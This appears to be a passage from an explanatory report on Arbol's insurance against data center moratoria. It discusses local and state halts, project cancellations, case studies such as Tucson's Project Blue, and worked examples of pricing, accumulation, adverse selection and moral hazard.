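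State action can have a much larger effect than local bans. BloombergNEF's estimate for the Texas audit alone is more than 20 times the capacity that Tom's Hardware attributes to local bans. A developer deciding whether to buy insurance therefore has reason to watch its governor and legislature at least as closely as its county board.

In August, Aton described governors and lawmakers in other states as hesitant to follow New York. A month later, Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) listed Arizona, Kansas, New Hampshire, Ohio and Oklahoma as states where a pause could come next.

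Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025, and in March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause data center construction until Congress passed AI safeguards. The bill had not become law by early December 2026. If it did, many existing policies could become payable at about the same time, and Arbol would have nowhere in the country left to sell new ones.

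President Trump has tried to limit state regulation of AI, but that effort has largely left data center moratoria alone. In December 2025, he signed an executive order directing officials to prepare a proposal for Congress that would override state AI laws, but not state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. A federal law overriding local moratoria would help developers resume work, but some could lose an insurance payment if the law took effect before their waiting periods ended.

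## Projects stopped without a moratorium

Data Center Watch's count for the first half of 2026 includes 106 projects worth about $198 billion. It has not published how many of them involved a moratorium, but many of the disputes it describes ended in a refusal, a lawsuit or a developer's withdrawal. Arbol's published terms don't appear to cover any of these outcomes.

### What Data Center Watch counts

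Data Center Watch looks for disputes over large data centers in local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements. Its report *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers events up to March 2025, counts a project as blocked when local authorities deny it a permit or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition. A project is delayed when opposition has disrupted its schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. Most moratoria would presumably count as delays, along with lawsuits and long reviews. The 2026 figures may use different definitions.

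The dollar figures are the disclosed values of whole projects, even those that opposition only delayed, so the $198 billion does not measure what developers lost. In Santa Clara, California, the planning commission refused GI Partners a permit in March 2024, and the city council approved the project 176 days later. The 2025 list values this project at $79 million, which is what GI Partners paid for the property. The list gives no value for three other projects.

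The project count for 2026 also doesn't match the quarterly figures. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* gives 75 projects worth about $130 billion, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 45 projects worth $68 billion for the second quarter. The values sum to the reported $198 billion, but the projects sum to 120, which is 14 more than the reported count. Those 14 projects may have been in dispute in both quarters, but then the dollar total should also have been lower, unless they had no disclosed value.

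Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) found only 46 projects that were stalled, blocked or withdrawn because of opposition between January 2024 and May 2026, fewer than Data Center Watch found in the first three months of 2026. The two probably differ in what they count as a data center project or as opposition, so neither total is a reliable guide to a particular developer's risk.

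Data Center Watch sells its project-level data, and its free summaries don't separate out moratoria. Its 2025 report describes 16 projects individually and attributes none of the blockages or delays to a moratorium. Four of the six blocked projects ended when the developer withdrew. But the list predates most of the country's moratoria, so they probably account for a larger share of blockages and delays now.

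A more recent count by Relae breaks down cancellations by cause. Community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026).

| How the project ended | Projects | Do Arbol's published terms appear to apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Local government formally denied it | 7 | No, because refusing one project isn't a moratorium |
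| Local government banned data centers through zoning | 4 | Unclear, because a ban has no end date |
| Developer withdrew | 5 | No |

A moratorium usually delays a project instead of canceling it, so Relae's figures leave out many of the halts that Arbol insures. But they do show that the policy might help little with cancellations, since 12 of the 16 developers would have had no claim even if Arbol counted every zoning ban as a covered action.

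Uptime Institute (2026) finds that cancellations typically happen while developers are acquiring land or seeking zoning and planning approval. Construction has not started at that stage, so there are no idle crews to pay and no work for a moratorium to halt.

### Developers who withdraw or redesign

Opposition can shrink a project even if officials never reject it. DC BLOX, the company that later sued Nashville over its moratorium, proposed a $500 million data center of up to 195,000 square feet near Richmond, Virginia. In July 2024 the county's planning commission postponed its decision because of concerns about noise and appearance, and DC BLOX withdrew its application that November. Three months later it announced a 65,000-square-foot building, a third of the original maximum, on a part of the site that needed no rezoning.

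Rule changes can also contribute to a withdrawal. Natelli Investments dropped its applications for a 250-megawatt data center in Wake County, North Carolina, after protests and petitions. The developer blamed zoning ordinance changes that had delayed construction, according to *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026). An insurer would find it hard to tell how much the public opposition and the zoning changes each contributed to the withdrawal.

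A developer could even lose a payout by withdrawing. Suppose a developer holds the invented policy, which pays $20 million after a 90-day waiting period, and its county adopts a one-year moratorium. If the developer gives up on day 60, the insurer could argue that on day 91 there was no longer a project to halt. The developer might have to keep paying for its land option for another month to preserve its claim.

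### Project Blue in Tucson

Project Blue was a plan for a $3.6 billion data center campus on 290 acres near Tucson, Arizona. It would bring 180 permanent jobs and 3,000 construction jobs, according to Western Water's *Tucson rejects $3.6B data center proposal* (2025). The developer, Beale, had agreed to buy the land from Pima County. The site lay outside the city limits, and Beale wanted Tucson to annex it so the campus could use city water, as AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council rejects Project Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025) explained.

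On 6 August 2025 the mayor and council voted unanimously to end negotiations. Their motion, published by the City of Tucson, also canceled the public hearing on annexation. At the same meeting they began changing the zoning code so that applications for data centers would need the council's approval.

The vote denied Project Blue annexation, but Beale could still build on county land. *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor* (Cree, 2026) reports that crews were working on the site by July 2026, when a local recycling company stopped supplying them with water after a public backlash. *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (Kunichoff, 2026) reports that, as of 4 December 2026, the target for completion was 2028.

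Arbol's published terms don't appear to cover the council's vote, because the council rejected a single project's request and did not halt any construction. Beale itself would have to pay for any redesign of the campus needed to do without city water.

The recycling company's decision is even further from what the policy covers, because no government was involved. If the crews had stood idle for a week while the contractor found more water, the delay would have cost $1.05 million at the earlier example's rate of $150,000 a day. The policy would have paid none of that, even though backlash would have caused the delay.

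### Virginia's Prince William Digital Gateway

A project can also lose its approval. In northern Virginia, QTS and Compass Datacenters planned the Prince William Digital Gateway, which Data Center Watch valued at $24.7 billion, more than half the value of all the delayed projects in its 2025 report. The county approved the rezoning, but opponents worried about noise, the power grid and nearby historic sites, and activist groups filed at least three lawsuits.

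In October 2024 a county judge dismissed one of the lawsuits, but the plaintiffs appealed, and the project was still on hold in March 2025. In August 2025, in a case brought by nearby homeowners, a circuit judge declared the rezonings void because the county had not given proper public notice of the hearing. The developers, QTS and Compass, then needed to win on appeal or obtain a new rezoning.

The published terms don't appear to cover any of this. The county wanted the project to go ahead, and the court was ruling on whether one approval was lawful, not pausing data centers as a class. Losses from the months before the ruling would be no easier to claim, even though a lawsuit can make lenders and tenants hesitate long before a judge orders anything.

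Lawsuits can stop a project for as long as a moratorium can. A court order held up Amazon's planned data center in Warrenton, also in Virginia, for at least a year. At $150,000 a day, a year's delay would cost almost $55 million. A buyer worried about lawsuits would need a policy that listed them as a trigger, and the insurer would want to check the county's public notices before selling it.

### Pennsylvania's executive order

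In August 2026 Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who had previously championed investment in AI, signed an executive order tightening oversight of data center developments. Claims Journal mentions the order alongside the measures in Texas and New York, but describes only those two states as having enacted temporary halts.

Tighter oversight could require a project to provide more information or go through another review. Under the published terms, neither would be a covered action unless it halted or suspended construction. The order could still lead to a covered action later, for example if an agency stopped processing applications while it wrote new procedures.

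The distinction may seem arbitrary to a developer. Suppose a new state review delays a project by 120 days and costs the developer $18 million. The hypothetical policy would pay nothing. If the state had instead adopted a moratorium and lifted it after 120 days, the developer would have lost the same amount but received $20 million.

A policy could reduce this basis risk, the mismatch between payment and loss, by treating a very late decision as a halt. It might pay if an agency took more than 180 days to decide on a complete application. But agencies often ask for more documents, so the insurer and the developer would have to agree on when the application became complete.

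### Permanent rules after a pause

Even when a moratorium leads to a payment, the developer's largest loss may come afterward. WilmerHale notes that many local governments lift a moratorium once they adopt permanent standards, such as noise limits, water-use conditions and minimum distances from property lines. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, gave itself 18 months to write land-use and environmental rules, according to Data Center Watch. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium before it had received any proposals.

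The new rules may also require developers to share more of a project's benefits with the community. A Michigan bill would block local site plan approvals and utility connections until the data center's operator signed a binding agreement on matters such as local hiring and water use. New York is using its pause partly to write a framework for negotiations between developers and local governments, which could include payments for childcare and other community needs. WilmerHale advises developers to budget for such commitments early.

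Some permanent rules exclude data centers outright, leaving developers nothing to negotiate. In October 2024, Peculiar, Missouri, removed data centers from its zoning ordinance, ending a $1.5 billion project. New Brunswick, New Jersey, dropped data centers from the permitted uses in a redevelopment area before anyone had submitted a formal proposal, according to Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion*.

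In another invented example, a county pauses data centers and then adopts rules that apply to a four-building campus. The developer has to spend $35 million on sound walls and quieter cooling equipment. Wider setbacks leave room for only three buildings, and the fourth would have earned $15 million a year after costs, or $150 million over ten years. The developer holds the same $20 million policy. The example leaves out interest and the premium.

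| | Rules follow a 120-day pause | Rules follow an 80-day pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the delay | $18 million | $12 million |
| Sound walls and cooling | $35 million | $35 million |
| Loss of the fourth building | $150 million | $150 million |
| Policy pays | $20 million | nothing |
| Developer's remaining loss | $183 million | $197 million |

After the 120-day pause, the policy pays more than the delay costs, but less than a tenth of the total loss. The delay from the 80-day pause costs less, but the developer ends up $14 million worse off because the county finished its rules before the waiting period ended. Vested rights might save the fourth building, but only if the developer had made enough progress before the pause began.

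If a permanent ban replaced a moratorium on day 80, the developer would lose the whole project, but the insurer might argue that the moratorium had ended ten days before the 90-day waiting period did. A buyer could ask for wording that treats a ban as a continuation of the moratorium it replaces.

### Buying cover against backlash

Claims Journal ran its launch story under a headline about protecting data centers from "growing backlash". A buyer who took that literally could badly overestimate the policy's value, because it covers only moratoria. Suppose a developer thinks opposition has a 20% chance of stopping its project during the policy's term, but a moratorium has only a 5% chance of stopping it for more than 90 days. If the $20 million policy covered every kind of opposition, it would pay $4 million on average. With only moratoria covered, it would pay $1 million. A buyer who assumed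 the broader coverage would think a $1.5 million premium was a bargain, but it exceeds the policy's average payout.

The buyer may still want the policy, since people often pay more than the average loss to avoid a very large one. But it would need other protection against the remaining 15%. A developer that still needs a rezoning, for example, might benefit more from a land contract it can cancel if the council votes no.

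## Pricing the risk, and the incentives the cover creates

To set a premium, an insurer has to estimate how often moratoria happen and how long they last. It also has to survive a year when many of its policies pay at once. Siddhartha Jha, Arbol's chief executive, says the company's past work on weather gives him confidence that it can also price political risk.

### The comparison with climate risk

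Jha describes moratorium cover as "not that dissimilar to what we have done in climate risks", according to Claims Journal. He says Arbol has stayed profitable by covering extreme weather that many mainstream insurers consider uninsurable. A month before the launch, he argued that data centers would force insurers to rethink how they model risk (Willard, 2026, *Data centre build-out will force industry to rethink approaches to risk modeling*).

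The comparison has some merit, because severe droughts and moratoria are both uncommon in any one county and local conditions affect the likelihood of both. Arbol looks at regional water supplies, grid capacity, power rates and how the jurisdiction has treated data centers. These are sensible choices, because residents complain most about water and power. In *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker*, Adhikari (2026) found that water was the leading reason for moratoria in the records of local government meetings, followed by strain on the grid, noise and generator emissions. Arbol hasn't mentioned noise among its data.

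State law could also help an insurer set prices. According to *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of moratorium law and practice, Pennsylvania and Virginia don't allow local moratoria, and West Virginia banned them for data centers in 2025. A policy in Loudoun County, Virginia, the world's largest data center market, should therefore be cheap, but the county can still stop a project without triggering the policy. In March 2025, Loudoun began requiring special approval for data centers in key industrial districts that had allowed them by right.

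Insurers have less history to draw on for moratoria than for hurricanes. Arbol's parametric products rely on markers "informed by historical data", according to McKinsey's *Scaling a niche start-up into a necessary one*. Atlantic hurricane records go back to 1851. Bommarito found 213 moratoria with known dates, nearly all covering data centers. Local governments adopted 189 of them between January 2025 and April 2026, with 59 in 2025 and 130 in the next four months. An insurer that expected the 2025 pace to continue would have underestimated the number adopted in those four months by a factor of more than six.

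Politics also changes in ways that weather doesn't. County commissioners can copy a neighbor's moratorium, repeal their own after a lawsuit, or lose an election. Jha isn't worried that moratoria will keep spreading. He says that political attitudes are still changing, that the largest cloud companies are getting better at working with communities, and that many data centers still get built.

### A price for the invented policy

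Suppose that in any year there is a 5% chance that a moratorium stops a project insured under the invented policy, and a 60% chance that it then outlasts the 90-day wait. The chance of the $20 million payment is 3%, so the expected payment is $600,000 a year:

0.05 × 0.60 × $20 million = $600,000

The premium has to be higher than the expected payment of $600,000, because the insurer also pays staff and brokers and needs a return on the capital behind the policy. If these add $400,000, the premium is $1 million. Doubling the chance of a moratorium to 10% doubles the expected payment to $1.2 million, so at the same premium the insurer loses money on average even before its other costs.

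| Yearly chance of a moratorium | Expected payment if 60% outlast the wait | Expected payment if 90% outlast the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $600,000 | $900,000 |
| 10% | $1.2 million | $1.8 million |
| 33% | $4 million | $5.9 million |

The last row shows what would happen if the chance rose as quickly as the monthly number of new moratoria did between 2025 and early 2026.

A 5% chance is close to the national average. GatherGov, the company behind Adhikari's tracker, monitors more than 9,000 cities and counties, and 270 of them adopted a moratorium between January and early September 2026. That is 3% in about eight months, or a little over 4% a year. But most of the monitored places probably had no data center project, and a live proposal often provokes a moratorium, so the chance is likely higher wherever a developer wants insurance.

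Some of those moratoria would exempt an insured project already under way. Bommarito found no exemptions in 77% of the 348 moratorium texts analyzed in detail, although vested rights might still protect some developers.

An insurer also has to choose between very different counts of moratoria. By August, the National League of Cities had found only 76 local governments that had attempted a moratorium or ban, though the true number was probably higher, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). An insurer that relied on that count would set its premiums far too low.

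The 60% figure also looks low. Among 154 moratoria with a stated length in days or months, Bommarito found a median of 365 days and a minimum of 90. Officials often extend them. DeKalb County's moratorium was originally 100 days but now runs until March 2027, according to Adhikari. On 9 November the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to 30 June 2027, as Greenwood (2026) reported in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. Adhikari counted only five repeals and three expirations, although many of the 270 moratoria were too new to have expired.

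The price also depends on how long the policy lasts. With a 3% chance of payment each year, the chance of a payment over four years is about 11.5%, which makes the expected payment $2.3 million. If the insurer sells one-year policies, it can raise the price or refuse to renew as opposition grows, and the developer may lose its cover during construction. With a four-year policy, the insurer has to keep the original price however much the politics change.

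Political conditions for data centers changed within two weeks of Arbol's launch. By the day after the 3 November midterm elections, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers in 2026, and 46 of the results favored tighter controls, according to Greenwood. Data Center Watch (2026) found in *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* that 12 of the 34 governors whose elections had been called supported a ban or moratorium. One of them, New Hampshire's Kelly Ayotte, has proposed a temporary pause on data centers in the state's 2027 budget.

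Data Center Watch points out that campaign promises don't always become policy, and governors may need their legislatures to act. But analysts quoted in the CBS News article *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* expected the results to slow construction. The price of a four-year policy sold on launch day wouldn't have reflected any of this.

### Fifty policies and one state order

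Suppose the insurer sells 50 of these policies, each with a 3% chance of paying. It would pay out an average of $30 million a year. If the risks are independent, meaning that a moratorium in one place doesn't change the chance of one elsewhere, most years will be fairly close to that average. The insurer would have no claims in about one year in five, and the chance of it paying more than $100 million in any given year would be less than 0.5%.

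Suppose 15 of the projects are in the same state, and the governor halts all data center construction there for a year. All 15 policies pay, and the insurer owes $300 million because of one order. This is an example of accumulation, in which one event makes many policies payable at once. The average yearly payout could still be $30 million if each policy's chance of paying remains 3%, but the insurer needs to be able to pay ten times that average in a single year.

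A $300 million bill would be a third larger than Arbol's gross written premiums in 2025, which were about $225 million. But premiums don't measure the capital available to pay claims, and the outside companies that back much of what Arbol sells might bear most of the loss. At $1 million each, the 50 invented policies would bring in $50 million a year, so the bill from the state order would equal six years of their premiums.

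A group of 15 projects in one state is plausible. New York has more than 2 gigawatts of data center capacity committed or in the early stages of development, according to DC Byte's *What New York’s Data Center Moratorium Means for the Wider US Market*. At 100 megawatts each, that would be about 20 projects, though New York's order affects only some of their permits and not every developer would buy insurance. The Texas audit covers at least 250 projects.

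State action is also hard to predict. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* reports that, by 8 June 2026, eight more states had proposed moratoria since the institute's earlier review. Most such bills never become law, and Maine's failed because it lacked one exemption, which no data on water or power rates could have predicted. A new governor could also suddenly change the odds. If an election raised the chance of a payment in our insurer's largest state from 3% to 20%, the 15 policies there would have an expected cost of $60 million a year, twice the original figure for all 50 policies.

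Local moratoria can cluster too. Adhikari found 88 places where the meeting records cited another jurisdiction's moratorium as a model, precedent or trigger. In Georgia, Douglas County adopted a 90-day pause in March 2025, DeKalb County followed that summer, and at least 23 more jurisdictions had joined them by April 2026.

Bommarito attributes this spread to news coverage, shared lawyers and planning consultants, and regional meetings of officials. Developers also contribute, because they may take a project blocked in one county to the next, where it provokes the same reaction. An insurer with ten policies in neighboring Atlanta-area counties would therefore be much less diversified than the number of policies suggests.

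### Buyers who know more than the insurer

Developers who expect a moratorium have the strongest reason to buy insurance against one. Insurers call this adverse selection. It causes losses when buyers know something about their own risk that the premium doesn't reflect.

A developer may know a great deal about the risk of a moratorium because it meets county officials, attends hearings and hears residents' complaints before they reach the news. Moratoria often surface in public meetings six to 12 months before they take effect, according to Adhikari. In September, 232 jurisdictions had ordered a staff study or legal review, a stage that led to adoption more often than not. Arbol's published terms exclude only places with active moratoria, so a developer in one of those 232 could apparently still apply for cover.

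Suppose 100 developers are considering the hypothetical policy. Ninety are in quiet counties with a 2% yearly chance of a moratorium, and ten are in counties where the chance is 32%. The average chance is 5%, so the insurer charges everyone $600,000 before adding its costs and profit. But the expected payout is $240,000 for a developer in a quiet county and $3.84 million for one in a high-risk county.

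If half the developers in quiet counties decide the policy is too expensive and everyone else buys it, the expected payment rises to about $895,000 per policy. The insurer loses almost $300,000 on each one. If it raises the premium to $895,000, more of the low-risk developers leave and the average rises again. In the worst case only the ten high-risk developers remain, and the premium has to be at least $3.84 million.

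No public evidence shows whether this is happening to Arbol. Jha's statement that companies with tens of billions of dollars of construction have lined up could mean that demand is broad, or that the most worried developers came first.

### How an insurer could limit its losses

The most direct answer to adverse selection is to charge different prices in different places. Arbol already varies its premiums sharply by location, permit category and project. If the insurer in the example could identify the ten hostile counties, it could charge each group a price that matched its risk, and no one would have a reason to leave. The insurer could pay for the meeting records that a careful developer reads, but it would still miss private conversations.

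A county's history is becoming a poorer guide to its moratorium risk, however, because some places now impose restrictions before anyone has proposed a project, according to Data Center Watch. Florida went from almost no discussion of moratoria to 37 jurisdictions in a formal process within months, according to Adhikari, so most of those places would have looked safe a year earlier.

The insurer could also refuse to cover places where officials have begun working on a moratorium. But by September, 632 jurisdictions had taken some formal step toward one or had already adopted one, so this exclusion would remove many of the customers who most want the policy. The insurer could also delay the start of cover. Federal flood insurance normally takes effect 30 days after purchase, which discourages homeowners from buying it when a storm is already on the way. Because moratoria can take months to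 develop, an insurer might need a delay of six months or more.

To control accumulation, the insurer could limit how much it sells in each state. If it sold no more than five of the hypothetical policies per state, a single governor's order could cost it at most $100 million, but it would need customers in at least ten states to sell all 50 policies. Smaller payments would also reduce the insurer's potential losses, though they would cover less of each developer's loss.

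Spreading policies across states works best when moratoria stay local. LexisNexis' *Insuring for Climate Change* describes how CCRIF, a Caribbean insurance pool for governments, covers many countries, so that one hurricane is unlikely to make all of them eligible for payment, and divides them into zones with separate payment formulas. Moratorium insurance could similarly set local prices within a national pool.

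But opposition to data centers is already national, and an election can change the risk in dozens of states on the same day. If Congress passed a national moratorium that outlasted the waiting period, all 50 hypothetical policies could pay out, for a total of $1 billion.

Reinsurance would also help. If reinsurers bore 80% of every claim, the insurer would owe $60 million of the $300 million bill. Arbol has experience with such arrangements and advertises "flexible, dedicated risk capacity" for its products, but doesn't publish an amount. Reinsurers have the same short record of moratoria to work from and may charge heavily for the uncertainty.

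Investors could eventually take some of the risk as well. Zurich expects insurers may soon need to turn data center risks into securities and sell them to investors (Illien, Doenecke and Naik, 2026, *Zurich Sees Data Center Boom Spurring Insurance Securitization*). The investors would earn a return in most years and lose money when claims were large. The consultancy Oliver Wyman sees standard triggers and pooled portfolios as ways to attract investors (Willard, 2026, *Standardised parametric triggers & portfolio aggregation to drive ILS into digital infrastructure*).

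Arbol tailors its policies to individual projects, which could make them hard to standardize. Separate triggers for New York's permits and Texas's grid approvals would reduce each buyer's basis risk, but an investor would find 50 differently worded policies much harder to evaluate than 50 identical ones.

### Investors, lenders and AI companies

Robert Hartwig, the insurance scholar, expects a slow rollout, partly because the product is so new. But he thinks the insurance could go a long way toward "calming the nerves" of AI investors.

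The size of the payment limits how much it can reassure a lender. Suppose a bank has lent $500 million to a data center developer at 8% interest. The interest is $40 million a year, so a $20 million payment would cover six months of it, which might prevent a default during a moderately long moratorium. If a permanent ban followed and the building never opened, the payment would repay only 4% of the loan.

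Lenders could also reduce adverse selection by requiring every borrower to buy a policy, since developers in low-risk counties couldn't then opt out. The United States similarly requires flood insurance for most federally backed mortgages on buildings in high-risk areas. There is no public sign that data center lenders require moratorium insurance.

Investors may prefer to avoid risky sites. Torys' *Approaching US data centers in a new political environment* (2026) advises them to seek more time to check a site before committing to buy it, and describes the project's effect on the community as central to those checks. These checks cost less than losing a project and can reveal opposition that would lead to a refusal or a lawsuit as well as a moratorium.

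AI companies also have reason to worry, even if they don't own the data centers. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publicly filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic Filing Reveals Concerns Over Data Center Pushback* (Raimonde, 2026) reports that the filing described public controversy over data centers' environmental impact and use of land and water. The company also warned that trouble securing electricity, or new rules limiting its availability, could raise costs and "limit our ability to scale our compute infrastructure".

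The filing is weak evidence of demand for Arbol's policy. Companies going public list almost anything that could go wrong, and Anthropic's list runs to 93 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The passages Raimonde quotes don't mention moratoria, but they show that a company dependent on data centers considers local opposition relevant to its investors. A September poll by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, which Raimonde also cites, found that 65% of voters opposed AI data centers in their area and 11% supported them.

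If a moratorium delayed a building that Anthropic planned to rent, the insurance would pay the developer or its lender, and Anthropic would still be short of computing power.

### Would insured developers negotiate less with residents?

People sometimes take less care to prevent a loss once they are insured against it, a problem called moral hazard. A developer with moratorium insurance might spend less on quieter equipment, public meetings or local benefits, because a moratorium would cost it less. But insurance could encourage developers to spend more on these measures if the insurer charges lower premiums to those less likely to provoke a moratorium.

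In an invented example, a developer has a 3% yearly chance of a moratorium that outlasts the 90-day wait and costs it $30 million. By spending $400,000 a year to address residents' concerns, it can reduce that chance to 1.2%. The example leaves out shorter moratoria and the other benefits of good relations with neighbors.

| Developer's insurance | Yearly value of reducing the risk | Worth $400,000? |
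|---|---|---|
| None | $540,000 | Yes |
| $20 million policy, premium stays the same | $180,000 | No |
| $20 million policy, premium falls with the risk | $540,000 | Yes |

Without insurance, reducing the chance by 1.8 percentage points saves the developer an average of $540,000 a year. With insurance, the developer bears only $10 million of the loss, so the same effort saves it $180,000. The insurer saves the other $360,000. If it passes that saving on through a lower premium, the developer again has a good reason to spend the money.

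Arbol's published data mostly describe a place rather than a developer's conduct, so a developer could probably lower its premium by choosing a county with plenty of water and spare grid capacity. Arbol also considers each project's exposure, but it hasn't said whether holding public meetings or agreeing to noise limits would lower the premium.

The federal flood insurance program links prices to prevention by giving policyholders discounts of 5% to 45% in communities that do more than the minimum to reduce flood damage. Inspectors can verify those measures, for example by checking that a town has kept buildings off its floodplain. An insurer would have more trouble verifying that a developer has treated its neighbors well, though it could check for a signed agreement with the city.

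Such an agreement can cost far more than a discount would save. St. Louis negotiated about $15 million in community benefits in return for a proposed data center, according to Route Fifty. The developer also agreed to targets for hiring, wages and transparency. Even if an insurer waived the hypothetical policy's entire $1 million premium each year, the developer would need 15 years to recover $15 million.

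Developers have other reasons to negotiate. Most of the cancellations Relae counted came from refusals and withdrawals, which Arbol's published terms don't appear to cover, so an insured developer still needs support from officials and residents. Some AI companies have also made public commitments. Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases* promises water-efficient cooling and work with local leaders at data centers the company develops with partners. The company is still exploring how to address its effect on electricity prices where it leases space in existing data centers.

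More specifically, the fixed payment can give an owner a reason to delay a settlement just before the waiting period ends. Suppose the invented policy's owner loses $150,000 a day and could reach a deal with the county on day 88 that ends the moratorium. It would have lost $13.2 million and would receive nothing. If it waited until day 91, it would have lost $13.65 million but would receive $20 million, leaving it $19.55 million better off than if it had settled on day 88.

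The same incentive could delay lawsuits. Olive Branch, Mississippi, overturned its moratorium almost immediately after a developer sued, according to Adhikari. An insured developer might wait for its payout before suing. After that, it would bear the full cost of each further day of the halt and would have a strong reason to end it.

A policy that paid $150,000 for each day after the 90th would remove the sudden jump. But it would also cover the developer's whole daily loss from then on, so the developer would have little financial reason to hurry. If the insurer instead paid only part of that loss, such as $75,000 a day, the developer would still save money by settling sooner.

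An insurer could also refuse to pay for a moratorium that the developer had helped cause. The nuclear delay program in the Energy Policy Act of 2005 excluded costs from events within the reactor owner's control. For a data center, that kind of exclusion could cause long disputes over why residents opposed the project. They may oppose it because the developer hid its water use, because they dislike AI, or both. Parametric insurance is supposed to avoid the need to investigate such questions.

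The effect on residents also depends on where developers go. AI Now Institute's *Moratoriums* warns that local pauses can push projects into neighboring areas with weaker protections, citing a project that moved across a state line after opposition in Memphis. Lower premiums in places with little opposition could encourage more such moves. Some of those places may welcome the jobs and tax revenue. In others, residents may object just as strongly but be less organized or have less influence over their officials.

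Singapore's moratorium had a similar effect on a larger scale. It began in 2019, lasted three years, and pushed investment into nearby Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia, according to DC Byte.

Insurance could also change how officials behave. A county board might feel freer to extend a pause if it knew the developer would receive $20 million. The board might also lose leverage, because the developer could afford to wait for the pause to end instead of offering concessions. Officials may never learn that a developer is insured, since a private policy wouldn't necessarily be public.

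Nobody has yet tested any of these effects for moratorium insurance, because Arbol has published no sales, premiums or claims. A useful study would need to compare insured and uninsured projects that are similar and in similar places, since insured developers may have chosen riskier counties or bought cover because they already expected trouble.

A payment also wouldn't resolve the dispute that led to the moratorium. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that opposition is likely to persist unless officials and companies use the pause to gather data, become more transparent and work with residents. A developer that collected $20 million and did none of this could face the same opposition at its next hearing.
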